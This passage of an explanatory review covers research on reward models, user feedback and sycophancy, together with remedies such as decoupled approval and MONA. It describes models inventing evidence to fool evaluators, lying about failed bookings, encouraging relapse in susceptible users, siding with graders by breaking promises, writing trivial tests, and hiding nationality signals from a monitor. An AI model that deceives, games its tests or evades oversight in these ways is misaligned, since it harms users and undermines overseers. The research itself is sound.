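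| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% reported in the study's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong answers in both cases. With the reward model made for the reading task, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

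Carelessness does not seem to explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training. They also had a financial reason to be accurate, since a correct verdict on the reading task paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50.

The evaluators' stated confidence is less informative. In the programming task, they earned $9 for being certain and right, $4 for being 75% sure and right, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A wrong verdict paid $1 if they were certain and $2 if they were 75% sure. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming to be 75% sure and $2 from admitting uncertainty. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as probabilities. Evaluators could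 still expect to earn more by giving the verdict they thought more likely, so the incentive to overstate confidence does not affect the acceptance rates.

The evaluators' explanations suggest how the trained models fooled them. Before training, the reading model sometimes started by arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, it kept to one side and invented more plausible evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

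Wrong programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. In one example, the initial program was tidy enough for the evaluator to find its mistake. The trained model's program for the same problem passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the initial program.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading answers.

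### Did missing information cause the effect?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could score whether an argument sounded right but could not check it.

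The model in training did not see enough of the story either. The code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-4o, to check the shortened stories, and it classified about 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. When the researchers reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could hardly increase its reward by answering correctly, so the main way left to increase it was to improve the argument.

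They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original study.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories and again withheld the text from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full text was essential to the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The new model or the new instructions were therefore enough to remove that pattern, which suggests that the missing information was not entirely responsible for it, although their summary says it was.

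They reran only one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model, and had no people judge the results. They can't tell whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Even if the answers had, better accuracy would limit the harm. Suppose half of 100 answers are wrong and people accept 70% of the wrong ones, as they did after the original training. People would then accept 35 wrong answers. If only 28 were wrong, they would accept about 20 at the same rate, fewer than the 23 they would have accepted before the original training.

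The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense programs that evaluators struggled to read. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect on programming, and they did not repeat the training.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design. Real evaluators often lack time to check a long article, they argued, so a reward model without access to the article simulates their situation. They said they had not instructed the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such, and that many companies without the largest computing budgets also have to shorten texts. The critics answered that the paper never mentioned these choices. They added that in the earlier research the design drew on, judges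 who lacked the full story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the model in training. Withholding the story from the reward model imitates, though too harshly, a hurried evaluator who can at least search the text for a few minutes. But hiding most of the story from the model in training, which has to answer, removes its honest way to earn a higher reward and does not imitate an evaluator.

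Wen and colleagues showed that people accept more wrong answers from models trained in this way, and the critique does not overturn those human judgments. Chandna and colleagues showed that, at least on the reading task, the results are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this incentive has already affected products trained on users' feedback.

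Questions about values resemble the original set-up more than the repaired one, because no text can show whether the novelist ought to want bluntness.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase. On a set of marketplace tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and literally true statements that give a false impression. These results describe the model's language, so they do not show how many people would have been misled.

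### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

As with the robotic hand, none of these results requires a model to know that anyone is judging it. But some models reason about what the grader, the person or program that scores their outputs, will reward. This is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a model that gives honest answers because its developers want honesty looks the same as one that expects honesty to score well.

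*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. The approach resembles de Quidt and colleagues' experiments with opposite announcements, except that the two groups are copies of the same model. One copy trains on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts which imply that the grader prefers one thing and users prefer the opposite. The other copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then behaves as its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

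The model has to learn both that the grader likes a certain style and that users don't share that preference. If it learned only the first, it might adopt the style because it assumed that users liked it too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve the statement or realise that it was being tested.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to four stages of a training run for a version of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They first used trivial matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described a conflict between the grader's preference and that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or between the grader's preference and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on.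 When the conflict was between two of the other sources, the model's tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing the documents.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents implied either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The early version broke its promise in 40% of runs when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 24% when they implied that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

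Højmark and colleagues average their style results on the log-odds scale because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, the gap in promise-breaking is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Before it trained on any documents, the late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents about a grader that rewards finishing therefore left its behaviour almost unchanged, while those about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its word. A similar gap appeared in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

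The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. It usually identified the party a model had learned to please, although a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. They also examined two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. In one, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one style question, but in the other it rose only from 2 to 15.

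The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code, so the experiment does not show that models trained on human annotators' judgments learn to reason about the annotators in the same way. The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run, and the increase was clear on some tests but uncertain on others. Most of the tasks were short, and the invented knowledge did not always appear when it was relevant.

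The findings still matter for annotators who judge a model's honesty. If the late version believed that annotators rewarded honesty, it would usually keep its promise in front of them, so they would have no reason to mark it down. If they caught it breaking a promise and penalised it, training might teach it more about what graders reward without making it more willing to keep promises when nobody checks. Højmark and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and cite earlier work in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

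## What models learn from users' approval

A user who presses thumbs-up is rating a reply about her own marriage, health or novel, while an annotator rates replies to other people's questions and doesn't have to live with the advice. The user knows better whether the reply suits her, but she also has more reason to enjoy being told she is right.

A user may see only part of what the system did. If an assistant says it has booked her a table, she sees the message but not the error that the restaurant's computer returned. She may also give her rating days before she arrives and finds no reservation.

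The model usually has more information about a user than about an annotator. In ordinary RLHF, it has no information about who will judge a reply, so training favours replies that please annotators on average. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can tailor each reply to what the user will approve of.

### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a company trains a model on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, and had other language models play the users. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations so that the trained model would not see the same one twice.

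In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who scored its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these with KTO, a method that learns from individual good and bad examples rather than pairs of replies. They repeated this with the updated model until users' satisfaction stopped rising.

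In the first of the experiment's four settings, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, and approved when it encouraged them. One user, a chef, had promised his wife after an overdose that he would stay off heroin, but wondered whether a small dose would help him impress a food critic that night. The trained model told him that taking it was a great idea.

In the second setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool always failed. Users tended to give low ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the user might not want to go after all.

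Users in the third setting were unsure whether to take a risk. In the simulation, those who took it had a good experience and were happier for the rest of the conversation, so the model got higher ratings by talking them into it. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection probably wouldn't matter much. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling free, and the model congratulated them.

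In the fourth setting, politics, the model learned to infer users' opinions from their questions and agree strongly, even when those opinions were extreme. When a user suggested that real change sometimes requires violence, the model praised Stalin.

Before training, almost all of the model's behaviour was acceptable, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. On the worst therapy topics, the share of harmful replies to users who rewarded them rose to about 100%. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model. Some of the behaviour also spread between settings, as when a model trained only to advise on risky actions consistently lied about bookings too.

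Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming. They distinguish it from tampering, in which a system changes what the user wants, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. The chef already wanted the heroin, and the model learned that he would reward it for agreeing.

### Singling out the users who can be swayed

Many people in therapy would presumably rate a hard truth higher than encouragement to relapse, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Most approved of sound advice, and a minority approved of harmful encouragement. The model could see a short profile of each user, which described the first kind as independent and the second as easily led by the chatbot.

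Even when only 2% of users could be swayed, the model learned to give harmful replies to them and appropriate ones to everyone else. The researchers showed one such model two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. The versions differed only in the character traits listed in his profile. The model praised the independent Mateo for recognising the harm and offered to help him find the causes of his anger, but it told the other Mateo to shout more often.

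Training can favour harmful replies even when only a small minority of users rate them highly, if the model can roughly identify that minority. Suppose a harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating by three points and lowers anyone else's by three. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model cannot tell them apart from the rest, harmful replies lower the average rating by 2.88 points, so training discourages them. But suppose a certain phrase appears in the profiles of 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others. Among 10,000 users, 180 susceptible people and 98 others then have the phrase. Harmful replies to these 278 people raise their average rating by about 0.9 points, so training favours harmful replies to people with the phrase and ordinary replies to everyone else.

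In a post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users probably matters more than their share. A service that collects a million ratings would get 20,000 of them from a 2% minority.

A model can also learn to target susceptible users from a clue that doesn't describe a weakness. In a further test, half the users were susceptible, and their profiles differed from the others only in saying that they liked red instead of blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles called people gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

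In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from what they wrote next. It gave harmful replies to 75% of the susceptible users, but also to 20% of the others, who would have rewarded good advice.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. When replying to a man trying to stay off methamphetamine, it reasoned that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". More often, its reasoning presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the person, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. Williams and colleagues are cautious about treating this as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply. They also used an extreme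 prompt that repeatedly asked the model for its deeper motives.

### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers gave their trained models three existing tests. The first measures how far a model's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution become more positive when the user likes the work or wrote it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

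| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

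Sycophancy scores rose somewhat for the politics model and for the therapy model trained only on susceptible users. The therapy model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model, and the model that talked people into risky actions appeared less sycophantic than before training.

The test questions don't include a user profile, so they don't trigger the behaviour the model shows only to susceptible users. The researchers expect that adding profiles would raise the scores considerably. A company could do this because it has its users' profiles, but an outside tester usually could not.

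### Safety training and filtering

To reduce harm, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round of training, in some runs as much as 75% of the total. This helped slightly in some settings but did little in the therapy setting. It did improve the test results, as the table shows, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, also read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. Different versions of this filter used a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles or a five-point harm scale. A further version used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits did not add up when versions were combined.

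Filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the model didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The filter still let such replies through, even though it had access to the error message and explicit instructions that hiding errors was deceptive.

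In therapy and politics, the model became harmful even though the filter caught most of the harmful conversations. Suppose the filter removes every reply that scores above 2 on the five-point harm scale. Among the remaining replies, those with a harm score of 1.2 might earn an average user rating of 5, and those with a score of 1.8 might earn 6. These replies are all mild, but they teach the model that more encouragement is better, and none shows it where to stop. The researchers think their models extrapolated in roughly this way. If they are right, a company would have to check whether users consistently prefer the slightly more harmful of two acceptable replies, as well as remove bad examples.

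Still, the filter's rejections could have served as a warning. In the therapy setting, the filter eventually rejected almost every conversation, which a company would probably notice. The company would have had no such warning about the film festival.

### What simulated users can show

The experiment shows that this kind of training can make a well-behaved model harmful when some users reward harmful replies. It did not measure how many real users do this. The researchers instructed simulated users to approve of harmful encouragement, and a language model judged much of the resulting harm. The researchers acknowledge that some of the set-up was unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never worked and risky actions that reliably turned out well.

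Their main defence is the 2% result. If a small minority is enough, critics would have to believe that almost no real users reward harmful replies, which is hard to believe of people with addictions. But the simulated minority was unusually easy to learn from, because its members approved of encouragement every time and of nothing else. Real users are inconsistent and mostly leave no rating, so a company's data might contain many susceptible people and still give a weaker signal.

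The simulation may also understate the danger. Its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase much. They attribute this to their training method and expect stronger methods to produce more effective manipulation.

The researchers also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on users' feedback or engagement. A handful of cases cannot show that this training caused the harm, especially since companion apps may attract more vulnerable users. Testing this with real people would require repeatedly releasing a model and retraining it on their approval, which the researchers considered too costly and possibly unethical.

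### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally did something similar on a much larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. Early usage and feedback led the company to change the model's instructions on the night of 27 April, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

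The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A weighted average shows how adding a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point worse than a frank one on the main measure and two points better on user ratings. If the main measure has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery loses 0.4 points overall. If the main measure's share falls to 60%, flattery gains 0.2 points, and training starts to favour it.

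OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the ratings, so its account cannot show how much they contributed. The company also says that the model's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The account is fairly credible because OpenAI had little to gain from blaming its own training.

The company's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial could hardly have caught the problem, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on those.

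Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

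### How agreement affects people

The simulated users could not be harmed, and OpenAI did not measure how its update affected users' judgment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of sycophantic AI on people's judgment in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

In the first two studies, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either agreed with the forum or took the poster's side. In the third study, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat their actions as justified or unjustified. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right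 they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
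| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but neither the label nor a warmer tone significantly changed how much the reply swayed their judgment.

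The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as mild approval. These effects therefore compare support with criticism, and some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people feel worse about themselves. This matters most in the live chat, where nobody had established who was in the wrong, so a chatbot told to condemn every participant must have been unfair to some. The imagined disputes are better evidence that agreement misleads people, at least by the standards of the forum. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone failed to apologise.

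Participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live chat, they rated its replies 0.46 points (9%) higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who had received support would rate the chatbot higher than one who had received criticism about 59% of the time. This preference is modest, but Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that strong optimisation can turn an even smaller one into near-constant agreement.

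Participants often described the agreeing chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In the October 2025 version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, they used these words about as often for the agreeing chatbot as for the critical one. Many may have wanted an impartial opinion and believed they had received one. Their approval would then be sincere, but it would reflect a mistake about the advice rather than a wish for flattery. A company that concluded from such ratings that users value agreement could therefore be wrong.

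People can recognise flattery when asked about it in a questionnaire. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than other chatbots. The gap was widest for uncritical agreement and much smaller for excitement, neither of which a thumbs-up button measures.

Sycophancy can also leave users' factual mistakes uncorrected. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) quizzed novices before and after they worked on problems with a chatbot. The less sycophantic of two versions moved significantly more of their wrong beliefs towards neutral or correct ones.

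### Evidence on newer models

Cheng and colleagues also tested how readily 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, support users without being told to. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where the Reddit forum had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and companies have since released several generations of models, so the figures are a poor guide to how sycophantic the models of late 2026 are.

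Two studies from 2026 compare an ordinary chatbot with deliberately altered versions, providing the middle condition that Cheng and colleagues lacked. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026), some participants chatted with a standard or a more sycophantic model while making decisions, and a control group did not. One set of estimates suggests that the standard model reduced the influence of people's initial leanings, while the more sycophantic one had no clear effect. This result is more encouraging about ordinary models than the Reddit disputes were, but the two studies used different tasks and do not measure a change over time.

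*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) is less encouraging about ratings. Participants discussed their opinions with an objective chatbot, an unmodified one, or one of two sycophantic versions. They rated the objective chatbot lowest for respect, at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic. Ratings of the unmodified chatbot did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version. A company that made its model more objective could therefore expect its ratings to fall.

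Yet participants had at least as many exchanges with the objective chatbot as with the others, averaging 3.57 with it and 3.28 with the most sycophantic one. Only the ratings gave the company a reason to prefer flattery.

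## Designs that separate the questioner's reward from the answer

The writing assistant has an incentive to steer the novelist because its question can change her answer, her answer changes the rating that follows, and training reinforces whatever came before a high rating. Some designs break one or more of these links, so the assistant gains less from steering her even if it still can. Filtering out bad conversations or penalising agreement leaves the links in place.

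### Judging an action the system did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and trains on her replies. The assistant may learn to make her more inclined to give high ratings. Their remedy is to separate the action the assistant takes from the action people rate. At each step, the system draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities. It carries out one, and people judge the other. Training then makes the judged action more or less likely, depending on the judgement.

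Suppose the writing assistant asks a leading question half the time and a neutral one the other half. Uninfluenced users would give the leading question 4 points and the neutral one 6. But the leading question puts users in a good mood, which adds 5 points to whatever they rate next. If they rate the question they just answered, the leading question gets 9 points and the neutral one 6, so training favours the leading question.

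With decoupled approval, half of all ratings follow a leading question, whichever question the user is rating. The good mood therefore adds an average of 2.5 points to both questions' ratings, and the neutral question keeps its two-point lead. Uesato and colleagues prove that if influence adds the same amount to every rating, the average change from training is the same as it would be without any influence. This holds even if the judges don't notice the influence.

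The proof fails if the influence depends on what people are rating. Suppose the leading question mentions that most writers prefer encouragement, and this convinces users that such hints are helpful. The hint then adds 5 points to ratings of leading questions and nothing to ratings of neutral ones.

| Question that users rate | No influence | Influence raises all ratings | Influence raises only ratings of leading questions |
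|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Neutral | 6 | 8.5 | 6 |

Training now favours the leading question, but only because the assistant already asks it often. If the assistant asks it a fraction *p* of the time, its average rating is 4 + 5*p*, which exceeds 6 when *p* exceeds 40%. Below 40%, training makes the leading question rarer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can tolerate such "self-aggrandizing actions" if the system rarely takes them, but they leave the proof to later work.

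The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. An agent trained in the standard way tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. A second agent, which received approval for its own actions and learned only from the immediate score, tampered in 18%. Decoupling reduced the rate to 6%, the same as for an agent whose feedback did not depend on the blocks, so the remaining cases were probably accidents.

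Most of the improvement therefore came from approval and short-sighted training rather than decoupling. Penalising tampering did not work. The researchers trained a detector to end an episode when it detected tampering, but the agent learned to avoid detection by moving each block a little at a time and still tampered in 84% of episodes.

The judge in these tests was a program that already knew how to do the task. Decoupling makes judging harder for people, because they have to evaluate something that did not happen. A novelist can say whether the question she just answered felt fair, but she would have to imagine how a different one would have affected her. The method also offers little protection if months of praise have changed which comments she approves of, since that raises her ratings of some comments and lowers her ratings of others.

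### Judging one step at a time

A rating for a whole conversation rewards everything in it, including a leading question at the start. A company could instead have people rate each step separately, judging whether the question was fair and whether the comments were accurate.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared these approaches on school mathematics problems. Models that learned from final answers and models that learned from worked solutions gave wrong final answers at similar rates (23.5% and 22.3% in one comparison). The models differed more in how often their right answers came from solutions with at least one faulty step. The rate was 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers alone and 3.8% for a model trained on people's judgments of each step. These two rates are rough because raters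 often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

The researchers also improved the reasoning without judging steps. They used final answers to train a reward model, then trained the language model on its scores, and the rate of faulty solutions fell to 5.5%. In mathematics, sound steps are presumably a good sign that the answer will be right, so a model that predicts right answers learns to favour them. A model that predicts high ratings may not learn to favour fair questions in the same way, because a fair question does not necessarily lead to a high rating.

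Judging each step also fails to remove the incentive to steer if training adds the scores together. Suppose judges give the neutral question 6 points for fairness and the leading one 5, and users later rate the assistant an average of 7.2 and 8.4 respectively, as in the earlier example of an assistant that flatters better than it criticises. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds later rewards to a question's own score, so the leading question totals 13.4 points and the neutral one 13.2. The assistant therefore learns to ask the leading question, even though the judges rated it less fair.

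### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each step only on its own score. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the system learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The rewards that actually arrive later count only towards the later steps. In the example, the assistant's choice of question depends on the judges' scores of 6 and 5, so it learns to ask the neutral one. The system can still take part in long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step would help.

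In one experiment, a language model summarised invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each applicant based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned 1 point and incorrect ones lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per application.

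With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above 0.4 and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. When the researchers changed the nationalities on the forms, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities made no difference. MONA didn't reward summaries based on the decisions that followed, so training didn't encourage the model to hide a signal in them.

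In another experiment, the model's position was closer to a questioner's because it helped set the standard for its own score. It wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. An evaluator checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA version earned less training reward but did better on tests the researchers kept back. An assistant that asks users what they want and is then scored on providing it can likewise benefit from setting itself an easy goal.

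The overseer has to give approval as a forecast, before the results are known. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals returned, because influencing a later decision could again raise a summary's reward. They describe a range of ways to construct approval. At the cautious end, an overseer approves a step only if it would help with a plan that the overseer could carry out. At the other end, the overseer bases approval on the final result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. The cautious versions give up good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen.

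It is not yet clear how well MONA works with a realistic overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits a third task from the original study, in which an agent can earn extra reward by blocking a camera. In the published data, an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases. An agent trained with MONA and ideal approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the ideal approval with a model that had to learn what to approve, the best agent still never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's pilot used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training may explain much of the failure.

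MONA also does not reduce sycophancy within a single reply, because a flattering comment can win approval immediately, without a plan that depends on later steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer believe its actions will turn out well.

### Feedback after the consequences

Someone who rates advice as soon as she receives it is partly rating her expectations, which the adviser can raise. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to keep expectations out of the rating by delaying it until the person has seen what the advice led to. Waiting for real consequences may be slow or harmful, so they simulate them.

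In the paper's main example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. A shopping assistant can see the product details, but she can't. If she rates the assistant at the end of the conversation, it can earn a high rating by falsely telling her that a television has 8K. With the paper's method, a simulator shows her that the television she bought doesn't have 8K before she rates the assistant. As long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the assistant can't improve the simulated television by praising it, and it gains nothing by encouraging any mistakes the simulator might make.

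The researchers trained two versions of an assistant, using AI models as the customers and the simulator. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two versions. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and they could return it. Everyone then rated the assistant again. The benefit score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

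| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to choose the better assistant. For the version trained on immediate ratings, the first ratings also had no significant correlation with how much the customer benefited.

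Shopping suits this method because whether a television has 8K resolution is a clear matter of fact. Bad advice about a novel might lead to a publisher's rejection a year later, with no way to tell whether blunter comments would have prevented it. Even in shopping, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not have known if the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. A lucky outcome can also make bad advice look good, as with the simulated transplant patient who skipped a dose and felt free.

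Delayed ratings may even strengthen the incentive to change what people want. Bob, for example, would object to the first conspiracy video but approve of it once it had converted him.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts to hindsight for a different reason. If a system's early steps earn reward from later results, it can learn a series of steps that produces a good-looking result by means nobody would approve of. An overseer who judges afterwards therefore gives the system a reason to arrange the consequences she will see. Judging in advance protects against this, but it makes her easier to mislead about the consequences.

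### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the designers give the system only the person's goal. The system starts out uncertain about what she wants and treats her answers and choices as evidence. Uesato and colleagues point out that this uncertainty gives a system a reason to keep its sources of feedback reliable. Her answer is useful to the system only because it helps the system serve her, so distorting the answer would work against the system's own goal.

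Suppose 40% of users want flattery and 60% want blunt advice. To the users who want them, flattery is worth 9 points and blunt advice is worth 6. The wrong kind is worth nothing. If the assistant asks a neutral question, everyone answers honestly and the assistant can expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.2 points.

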